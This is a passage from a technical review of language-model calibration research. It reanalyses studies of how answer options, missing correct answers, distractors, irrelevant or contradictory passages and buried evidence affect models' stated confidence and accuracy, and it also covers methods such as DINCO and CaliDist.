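| ECE, stated confidence | 0.231 | 0.561 |
| ECE, token probability | 0.231 | 0.429 |
| Accuracy with the stated-confidence prompt | 71.0% | 36.5% |
| Accuracy with the token-probability prompt | 70.9% | 35.7% |

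Accuracy was almost the same with both prompts, so the extra error must come from the confidence scores. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence was roughly accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, stated confidence averaged about 94% in English and 93% in the African languages, even though accuracy halved, while token probability fell from 94% to 79%.

Grimbly leaves the cause open, partly because the two prompts led to different answers on 27% of the African questions. But where both prompts led to the same answer, ECE was still 0.105 higher for stated confidence, so the different answers can't fully explain the gap. The comparison also leaves out about 9% of African cases, where the models failed to give a readable answer and confidence.

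The result doesn't hold for every model and task. The extra error was almost zero for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was only 0.009 on AfriXNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A better test would save one answer and measure both kinds of confidence in it, as Kim and Kang did in English.

### Subject

Comparing a medical benchmark with a legal one seldom isolates the effect of subject, because source, format and difficulty usually differ too. Grimbly's study allows a comparison within a single design. On elementary mathematics, the raw difference in AUROC between the African languages and English was about half as large as on the whole test. This may be mostly because the answer options are largely numerals, which leaves less text to read in the African language, and have little to do with the subject itself. Reading seems to be part of the problem,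 because machine-translating the African questions into English closed about a quarter of the difference at equal English difficulty.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all their models were well calibrated on precise calculations. But those models also got most of the calculations right, so ease could explain it.

### Telling type from difficulty

An invented example shows how difficulty can produce an apparent effect of question type. Suppose a model's overconfidence gap is 5 points on easy questions and 45 points on hard ones, whatever they are about:

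| Type | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80% | 20% | +13 |
| People | 20% | 80% | +37 |

The model looks far more overconfident about people than about places, but the whole 24-point difference comes from the mix of easy and hard questions. Comparing the two subjects at each level of difficulty would show this.

If a model is equally accurate on two types of question, any difference in the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is a difference in confidence. So if question type has an effect beyond difficulty, the model is more confident about one type without being right more often.

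To look for one, a tester can estimate difficulty from separate runs or from other models, group both types of question into the same difficulty bands, and compare mean confidence within each band. The tester should then check that the two types have equal accuracy within each band, since they didn't in Grimbly's. It also helps to repeat the analysis with a second difficulty score, because the choice of score can change the result. In Grimbly's study, the AUROC difference for the hardest tenth of English questions was +0.06 with one score and +0.20 with another.

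This procedure doesn't work for questions with no valid answer, because accuracy on them is zero by definition. Wagner's comparison is a good substitute. It compares the model's confidence on unanswerable questions with its confidence on answerable questions that it got wrong, so accuracy is zero in both groups. The wording of the two groups should match as closely as possible, for example by changing a single fact in an answerable question to make its true premise false.

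A tester can also compare answer types by asking about the same fact in two directions. The answer to "Who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award?" is a person, and the answer to "In which year did Michio Sugeno receive the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award?" is a date. One direction may be harder than the other, so the tester would have to compare accuracy before attributing any difference in the gap between confidence and accuracy to the type of answer.

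## Answer options and plausible wrong answers

Giving a model a list of answers to choose from makes the question easier, since even a blind guess may be right, and shows the model alternatives it might not have produced itself. Both effects can shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy, but making the question easier doesn't improve the model's judgment of its own answers.

### Chhikara's experiment

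Chhikara tested nine models from the generation of GPT-4o on three datasets of factual questions, including SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. Each model answered every question in two settings. In the free-answer setting it used its own words, and in the other it chose from a shuffled list of the right answer and three distractors, plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The models were told in the prompt that the right answer was on the list. In both settings they stated their confidence as a number.

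The change on SimpleQA was enormous:

| Model and setting | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free answer | 35.1% | 0.450 | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o, with options | 73.4% | 0.037 | 77.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, free answer | 4.8% | 0.810 | 85.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, with options | 44.0% | 0.361 | 80.1% |

Chhikara concludes that distractors can substantially reduce miscalibration. The published accuracy and ECE figures support a more mundane interpretation, as shown in the right-hand column, which is not in the paper.

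### Why the error fell

Assuming again that nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, mean confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE. That gives GPT-4o a mean confidence of about 80% without options and 77% with them, and LLaMA-3-8B about 86% and 80%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for most of the drop in ECE when options were provided, 38 of 41 points for GPT-4o and 39 of 45 for LLaMA-3-8B.

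The models had been far too confident, and their confidence hardly changed. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy narrowed because they got more questions right.

This estimate is calculated from a published table, so it is approximate. GPT-4o's mean confidence with options could have been as low as 70% if it was underconfident throughout, but even then its confidence fell by at most about 10 points.

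The estimate also depends on how Chhikara counted unanswered questions. Suppose GPT-4o skipped a tenth of the free-answer questions, and Chhikara counted these as errors when calculating accuracy but excluded them from ECE. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered would then be 39%, and its mean confidence would be about 84% instead of 80%.

Guessing explains part of the rise in accuracy. If GPT-4o knew the answer to 35.1% of the questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would score

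$$0.351 + 0.649 \times 0.25 = 0.513,$$

or about 51%. That is 16 of the 38 points it gained. For LLaMA-3-8B the same sum gives 29%, or 24 of its 39 points. The remaining gain has to come from recognising an answer that the model could not recall, or from ruling out options that looked wrong.

Chhikara's list of answer options can't fix overconfidence when a user asks an ordinary question, because someone has to know the right answer to build the list. The experiment is better read as a demonstration that a multiple-choice benchmark can make a model look well calibrated even when the same model is overconfident by 45 points on the same facts without the options.

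### How much a list gives away

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain by ruling out options. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage into one long list and had the model assign an answer to each question. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, each wrong option has to be plausible only for that question, and a model may be able to discard a few without recognising the right answer. In the pooled list, the answers to the other questions are plausible candidates too.

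Eltahir and colleagues use "elimination credit" for the accuracy a model loses when the options from several questions are pooled into one list. They pooled five questions and their 20 options at a time on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. To check whether the longer, more awkward prompt caused part of the drop, they ran a control that kept the same questions and list length but replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then did at least as well as on the ordinary questions, so the plausible wrong answers had caused the drop.

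The study did not measure confidence, but its results suggest that the ordinary format can distort comparisons of overconfidence across models. If each model were equally confident in both formats, the ordinary format would make Qwen's overconfidence look 24 points smaller and Gemini's only 3 points smaller. The list of options raises a weak model's accuracy more, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks more.

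### Are larger models more easily distracted?

Chhikara also counted how often showing the answer options changed whether the model was correct. A question was "helped" if the model got it wrong without options and right with them, and "harmed" if the reverse happened. Harmed questions made up 8.0% of the changes for GPT-4o and 4.4% for LLaMA-3-8B, which Chhikara takes as a sign that larger models are more easily distracted.

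The trouble is the denominator. A model can only be distracted from a right answer if it had a right answer to begin with, and LLaMA-3-8B had very few:

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the free-answer setting | about 1,520 | about 207 |
| Harmed by the options | 137 | 62 |
| Harmed, as a share of harmed plus helped | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Harmed, as a share of answers first right | 9% | 30% |

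LLaMA-3-8B got about 95% of the questions wrong at first, so the list could help on far more questions than it could harm, which alone lowers the model's share of harmed questions. GPT-4o lost 9% of the answers it first got right, while LLaMA-3-8B lost 30%, which reverses the claim. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 30% is about 6 points.

The opposite conclusion is also uncertain, though. Some of LLaMA-3-8B's 207 right answers may have been lucky guesses, or wrong answers that the automatic judge accepted. If the judge accepted 2% of wrong answers, about 80 of the 207 would actually be wrong, and many of those would turn into errors when the model had to pick from a list. The counts are also incomplete. For GPT-4o, helped questions outnumber harmed ones by roughly 1,440, but the rise in accuracy corresponds to about 1,660. Chhikara seems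 to have left unanswered questions out of the counts.

A tester could largely settle whether the distractors make the model lose right answers by running the free-answer setting twice. If LLaMA-3-8B misses 25% of the questions it had answered correctly when the same run is repeated, the distractors cause very little of the loss.

### The rise on easy questions

On TriviaQA, though, some of the strongest models were worse calibrated when they had answer options. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083, and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.025 to 0.048. Chhikara connects this to how easy the questions are, writing that large RLHF-tuned models "can paradoxically suffer increased miscalibration on easier queries".

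There may be no paradox, because a model that passes from overconfidence to underconfidence can end up with a higher ECE. Invented figures show how well this could fit:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 90% | 83% | +7 | 0.07 |
| With options | 90% | 98% | −8 | 0.08 |

Here, as on SimpleQA, the list of answer options raises accuracy without changing confidence, yet ECE still rises. The example confidences in the prompts, all 91 or lower, make this increase more likely if they lowered the models' stated confidence.

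Faulty answer lists could produce a similar rise in ECE. If GPT-4o-mini wrote a distractor that was also correct, a model that chose it would be marked wrong, and on an easy set such cases could be a large share of the few remaining errors. The distractors may also have misled the models. Publishing the signed gap for each setting would largely separate underconfidence from the other two explanations, because underconfidence would make the gap negative, while faulty lists or real distraction would raise it. A rise of 0.012 in ECE is too small and too ambiguous to show that options make strong models overconfident.

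### When the right answer is missing

Chhikara's prompt promised the models that one option was right. Outside a test, a user or a search system may supply a list with no right answer in it, and this changes what a calibrated confidence would be:

$$P(\text{option is right}) = P(\text{option is right} \mid \text{list has the answer}) \times P(\text{list has the answer}).$$

Suppose a model would give an option 80% if the list were guaranteed to contain the correct answer. If only 90% of lists contain it, the model should give the option 72%. A model that still gives 80% will be overconfident by 8 points on average, and by the full 80 points on lists without the correct answer.

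In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". They reasoned that ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare the options, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is true. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell steeply. Calibration became much worse for "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model used too rarely. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

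Post-trained models have the same problem. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the right answer with "none of the above", and GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 31% of the time. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no model scored above 48.5%. The proposed explanation is that models pick whichever option looks least wrong. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning aimed at the problem raised accuracy on such questions only to 57.7%.

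#### Questions the model can solve

A model that picks a wrong option may not know the answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run. They used ten-option mathematics problems, removed the right option and let the model reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid and a scoring rule of 4 points for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

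| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Wrong option chosen on solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong answer to about a fifth of the problems it could reliably solve, despite being warned that this might happen and penalized for doing it. Kim and Jung filtered out questions where a remaining option might be equivalent to the right answer, but accept that a few may have slipped through. It would take many such questions to explain 19%, let alone 45%.

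Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 9.1% of its solved questions when the prompt gave the scoring rule and mentioned that every option might be invalid. This rose to 31.2% when the prompt gave only the scoring rule.

The size of the penalty made almost no difference. This is more surprising than it may sound. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of $k$ points for a wrong one, choosing an option pays when its chance $p$ of being right satisfies

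$$4p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{4+k}.$$

Raising the penalty from half a point to 2 points therefore raises the required chance from 11% to 33%. Yet GPT-4.1-nano chose a wrong option 46.8% of the time at the lowest penalty and 46.4% at the highest. The models may have ignored the penalty. They may also have responded to it properly, but with an implied confidence in their chosen option that was nearly always above 33%, which would be severe overconfidence in an option the model had previously rejected. Kim and Jung recorded only choices, not confidence, so either explanation could fit their results.

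Some of these errors may be reasonable responses to an apparent misprint. A model that works out an answer and doesn't find it on the list may pick the nearest option for this reason, as many students would. Asking for the model's confidence would help here too, because a model that treated the list as misprinted should report a low number.

#### Whether confidence falls

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the confidence of models that answer questions about videos. After they removed the right answer and added "none of the above", the models' confidence stayed close to its original level, and the models gave the wrong answers together much more probability than the new option. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "none of the above" 33.9% of the time. When it had neither that option nor any hint that the right answer might be missing, it objected to the list 2.4%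 of the time, and most of the other models never did.

The models were somewhat more likely to notice the missing answer if they had originally got the question right. Asking them to check each option against the video also helped. Qwen3-VL then noticed the missing answer 48.2% of the time, up from 17.4%, though its accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by 3 points.

#### How plausible the wrong answers are

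The video models did especially badly on questions about time and sequence, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the right one. Those questions also differ from the rest in other ways, and most of the models already did worse on questions that required reasoning about time.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" when the right dog breed was missing from the options. It did so for 3.8% of photographs when the wrong options were other dog breeds, but almost every time when they came from unrelated domains. The model could evidently use the option, but it failed to when the distractors were plausible. Tests of how a model handles missing answers should therefore use distractors as plausible as the ones it will meet in use.

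The same work also found that models made the opposite error, choosing "none of the above" when the right answer was listed. Eltahir and colleagues measured both errors on the same questions. When they deleted the right answer from a pooled list and allowed "none" only in the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still gave an answer to 69.8% of the questions. This fell to 24.2% in ordinary multiple choice with "none of these" printed as an option, but the model also wrongly rejected more of the lists that contained the right answer, 16.4% instead of 4.6%.

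Accuracy on answerable questions did not predict how often a model answered unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored 75% on the answerable questions in the pooled lists, but they answered 27.8% and 69.8% of the unanswerable ones, respectively. As with BullshitBench's nonsense questions, a fair test has to include valid lists and report both kinds of error.

### Considering the opposite

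Chhikara showed distractors partly because of research in psychology. People tend to look for reasons their first answer is right, and the "consider the opposite" technique prompts them to look for reasons it might be wrong. Chhikara cites two experiments. In 1984, Lord and colleagues found that people judged evidence about capital punishment more evenly if they asked themselves how they would have rated the same study if it had found the opposite. In 2000, Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's suggested price. The suggestion influenced their estimates less if they first thought of arguments against it.

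Chhikara's list includes the right answer, so it gives the model information about the truth that people don't get from considering the opposite. A proper test has to keep the answer fixed and measure whether thinking about alternatives changes the model's confidence in it.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to the same question from a model, showed it all five as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether a particular one was true. For a question about the third president of the United States, the ideas were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model had to judge Monroe. On short factual questions, seeing the other answers considerably improved P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that the proposed answer is true. It helped less on long answers such as computer code.

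Still, the model may have improved just by favouring answers that appeared more often in the list, rather than by reconsidering its answer. Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once. Listing each distinct answer only once would remove that clue.

Another approach is to ask a model for several guesses, with a probability for each, in a single reply. Tian and colleagues found this helpful on SciQ, but later results are mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews work in which models divided 100% among several candidate answers. This lowered calibration error on several datasets but made Qwen3-4B worse on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

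### DINCO and suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suspect that asking about all the candidate answers in one prompt hides a model's overconfidence, because the model can make the probabilities add up to 100% using arithmetic alone. Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), asks about each candidate in a separate prompt and checks whether the responses are compatible. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

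The idea behind it is that models are suggestible. If a model has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan, it might give a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These add up to 120%, although at most one of the claims can be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that a model is more likely to accept a claim simply because it appears in the prompt, especially when the model has little information of its own. They compare this to human suggestibility, such as how children's memories can shift to match what an adult suggests.

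In a test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate answers to each question separately, and its confidence scores for the ten were added up. Since only one candidate can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The total was higher on average for questions the model had got wrong, with a long tail of very high totals. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA.

This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is correlational, and a wrong answer is only a rough sign that the model lacks knowledge of the subject. Many totals were above 1 even for questions the model got right, so Qwen3-8B may also generally tend to say yes. But many totals for wrong answers were near 0, so the model was sometimes suitably doubtful.

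#### How it works

1. The model answers the question.
2. It produces alternative answers. Where possible this uses beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable wordings in play as the text grows. Otherwise the model writes a list.
3. In separate prompts, the model gives its confidence in its own answer and in each alternative.
4. A small additional model judges which answers mean the same thing and which contradict each other. Alternatives that repeat one another, or that are compatible with the main answer, count for less.
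5. The confidence in the main answer is divided by the weighted total.
6. The result is averaged with the share of repeated samples that agree with the main answer.

Let $f(c)$ be the confidence in answer $c$, $c_0$ the main answer, and $w(c)$ the weight from step 4. The total and the corrected confidence are

$$\beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\,w(c)\Bigr), \qquad f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}.$$

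Taking the maximum with 1 means that the correction can lower confidence but never raise it. If the model rejects all the alternatives, its original confidence is unchanged. The final DINCO score is the average of $f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)$ and the agreement between samples.

One of the examples concerns how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered 17 years, with 85% confidence. It then judged nine alternatives:

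| Answer | Confidence | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years (the model's answer) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Three years (the truth) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 11 years | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Eight years | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Six years | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Four years | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Two years | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Twenty years | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 12 years | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
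| 22 years | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 6.19 |

Dividing 0.85 by 6.19 gives 14%. A user who saw only one of these scores would think it reasonable, but together they show that GPT-4.1 had almost no idea which answer was right, and that it was slightly more confident in the right answer than in the one it gave.

#### Results

The main comparison gave each of the more demanding methods about ten calls to the model per question:

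| ECE / AUROC | P(True) | Agreement between samples | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Unlike in Chhikara's experiment, these improvements come entirely from changes in confidence, because the main answer, and therefore the accuracy, is the same in every column. AUROC also rose, so the method did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount. Dividing by the total raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729, even without the averaging in step 6.

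For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, agreement among even 100 samples did worse than DINCO with five alternatives and five samples. DINCO also needed the additional model that compares answers. Without that model's weights, the ECE of the divided confidence rose from 0.171 to 0.358, because different wordings of the same answer counted as competing answers.

The method did much less well when Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's written output, without token probabilities. ECE was still fairly low at 0.161, but AUROC was 0.605, below that of plain P(True). In the Tunisian example, this version gave at least 80% to every whole number of years from 1 to 10, so the scores gave little basis for ranking those answers. Step 6 also gives too much confidence to a model that repeats the same mistake. If GPT-4.1 had said "17 years" in every sample, its final confidence would have been 57%.

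DINCO's division can also lower confidence in good answers. Asked what a character in *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with 100% confidence, which the division cut to 17%. Many people would accept that answer, since the answer key has "a machine gun". But 17% seems a fair measure of the model's knowledge, because Qwen3-8B had also given 100% confidence to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and 99% to a jar of pickles.

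Like the human technique, DINCO uses alternative answers, but the model never sees them side by side or argues against its own answer. DINCO adjusts the model's confidence afterwards with arithmetic. This is useful to testers because confidences that add up to well over 1 across the candidates reveal overconfidence without an answer key.

The diagnosis assumes that a question has only one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of right answers grew, LLaMA-3.1-70B became more accurate while most ways of measuring its confidence gave lower values. DINCO could easily underestimate confidence in the same way. A model asked to name a moon of Mars might rightly give 100% to both Phobos and Deimos, and unless the comparing model classified the two answers as compatible, the division would cut the confidence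 in each to 50%.

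## Misleading and irrelevant text in the prompt

A prompt often contains more than the question. Users paste in background that turns out not to matter, and search systems add documents that may be off-topic or wrong. This extra text can widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy by making the model less accurate, more confident, or both.

### A red herring in an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Piyush Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. The passage added about 37 words to a typical 226-word problem without changing the right answer. The 38 models attempted every version of every problem five times.

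Accuracy fell by 12.3 points, from 58.7% to about 46.4%. Thirty-seven of the models did worse, and the most affected lost 27 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce this loss. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 14, but this difference could be due to chance. The errors were hard to detect from the written explanations, because the final answer followed from the reasoning shown about as often as before (85% of responses, against 86%).

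The paper's title overstates what the experiment measured. In a separate conversation, each model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models never stated how likely their answers were to be right, which is different from how difficult a problem is. The difficulty ratings were 0.18 points lower with the red herring, a small change that could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

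Agreement between the repeated runs can serve as a rough substitute measure of confidence. A score for how rarely a model changed its answer stayed at about 0.87 with or without the red herring. Accuracy fell, so by this measure the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 12 points. But Akimitsu ran the models at settings meant to make their output as repeatable as possible, so high agreement is weak evidence that a model was sure of its answer.

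#### Why the "easy" problems suffered most

The red herring did the most damage on problems that the model had rated as easy in their clean form:

| Model's rating of the clean problem | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, red herring | Fall | Share of right answers lost | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 points | 26% | 14% |
| Second | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 points | 21% | 13% |
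| Third | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 points | 17% | 20% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 points | 16% | 42% |

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it, and such cases were three times as common among the problems rated hardest. The drop in points was almost three times as large in the easiest quarter of problems as in the hardest, but the share of right answers lost was only about 1.6 times as large.

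Akimitsu also repeated the analysis using only the problems that a model solved at least half the time. Across all problems, each extra point of rated difficulty reduced the harm by 1.8 points. In the smaller set, the reduction was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The red herring clearly hurts on problems rated easy, but the evidence that it hurts more on them than on harder problems is fairly weak.

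### Retrieved passages that mislead

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how unhelpful passages affect a model's stated confidence. The model received a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two others. The two extra passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, either contradicted the right answer, covered a related topic without answering the question, or were irrelevant.

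The controlled comparison covered only two models, both with 8 billion parameters and both from the Llama family. These are averages over four question sets and over the three positions the supporting passage could take:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE / AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage alone | 0.093 / 0.684 | 0.108 / 0.653 |
| With two related passages | 0.142 / 0.580 | 0.131 / 0.598 |
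| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 / 0.549 | 0.121 / 0.606 |
| With two contradictory passages | 0.492 / 0.504 | 0.491 / 0.494 |

Contradiction did by far the most harm. Liu and colleagues report that it raised ECE by "31.6%" for Llama and "35.1%" for DeepSeek on the two question sets they examined most closely. These must be percentage points, because ECE roughly quadrupled.

Average confidence on those two sets stayed about the same. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, accuracy must have fallen by roughly 30 points or more. The models were about as confident when two other sources contradicted the reliable one as when they had the reliable source alone.

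Some of those errors would be hard to avoid for any reader with no other knowledge of the subject. One of the question sets, StrategyQA, has only yes-or-no answers, so both contradictory passages had to support the same wrong answer and outnumbered the correct answer two to one. Llama's AUROC on this set fell to about 0.33, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

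Related and irrelevant passages, by contrast, raised average confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra information in the prompt makes models more certain, even when it is useless. ECE rose much less, by 5 to 7 points for Llama and 1 to 2 for DeepSeek. The calibration tables don't give accuracy for each mix of passages, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the increase came from higher confidence and how much from extra mistakes.

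Retrieval can still improve calibration overall, even when the retrieved passages are imperfect. Liu and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found an average ECE between 0.42 and 0.52 with passages from a real search system, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 without any passages. The passages probably helped by raising accuracy.

#### When no passage has the answer

The presence of a single supporting passage mattered most in an earlier study by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*. They varied the number of supporting and unhelpful passages and measured confidence by agreement among 16 answers. A Llama model answered questions in English and a Qwen model answered questions in Chinese. Lower Brier scores are better:

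| Passages in the prompt | Brier score, English | Brier score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 supporting, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 supporting, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 5 supporting, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 |

Adding ten unhelpful passages to a prompt that already contained one supporting passage made practically no difference. Liu and colleagues likewise found that related and irrelevant passages had a small effect. When all ten passages were unhelpful, the models were strongly overconfident and also refused questions they could have answered without any passages.

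The change in Brier score overstates how much calibration improved, though, because the score also improves with accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 97% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.029, about the same as Llama with one supporting passage, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also left refusals out of these scores, so the scores for different conditions cover different sets of questions.

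The result also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. With one prompt for stated confidence, the Brier score in English improved from 0.445 with no passages to 0.139 with ten unhelpful ones, while agreement got worse.

#### Training a model to notice conflict

Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning models on about 2,000 examples that followed three rules. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge if the passages contradict each other, and do the same if no passage helps. The training examples included the model's written judgment of each passage.

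Across four models, this cut average ECE by about 11 points compared with a plain prompt. Putting the rules in the prompt without training cut it by about 6 points. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three of the models but fell by about 5 for Llama. Llama's ECE still dropped from 0.411 to 0.266, which must have come from lower confidence, since its answers became less accurate.

In one example, the question asked which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from, and the passages named Rigel VII (the right answer), Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before the training, Llama answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. Afterwards it pointed out the contradiction, ignored all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The new answer was also wrong, but a user would at least know from the low confidence not to trust it.

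### Evidence buried among other documents

In the studies above, the model could see all the extra text. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may have to find the evidence first. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested this in a September 2026 audit using an invented collection of financial documents. Models from six labs answered each of 41 questions three times. In the clean condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the buried condition it held the whole collection.

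| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | −11.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | −4.1 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | −8.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | −13.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | −17.8 points |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | −8.9 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to almost all of its answers. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were correct. Buried evidence did not cause this severe overconfidence, because the gap between confidence and accuracy was already 15.6 points with clean evidence, compared with 17.0 with buried evidence.

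Sánchez's published confidence ranges allow a rough split for all the answers that came with a number:

| Model and condition | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 88.2% | 80.5% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% | +18.9 |

Fable 5's accuracy fell by about 9 points on the harder task, but its confidence fell by only 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly changed.

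These changes are too small to establish with 41 questions. Sánchez later found that two of the questions were defective. With those two removed, the fall in accuracy was clearly distinguishable from chance only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The grading adds further doubt because the automatic grader rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried condition came with at least 80% confidence, but that share fell to about half after a provisional regrading. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed both defective questions in every run, they would account for nearly 5 points of its gap.

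Besides adding irrelevant text, burying the evidence sometimes made models use up their search budget, so that they had to answer anyway. This happened to Fable 5 in 55% of the buried cases and to GPT-5.6 Sol in 20%, but never to either model with clean evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in only 44% of these forced answers, compared with 88% of the buried answers it gave before reaching the limit. The difference partly reflects harder questions, but the search limit may have caused some of the errors. A model may also never have opened the right document, in which case the irrelevant text hid the evidence more than it misled the model.

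### CaliDist: using distraction to correct confidence

If distracting text can change a model's answer, that answer may be unreliable. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, ICML 2026) applies this idea by keeping the model's original answer but lowering the confidence assigned to it if distracting text changes the answer or the confidence.

They call the added texts distractors, although these are not wrong options in a list. There are three kinds:

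- An assertion claims that a different answer is right, for example by attributing it to Wikipedia.
- A probe asks whether the model thinks a different answer could be right.
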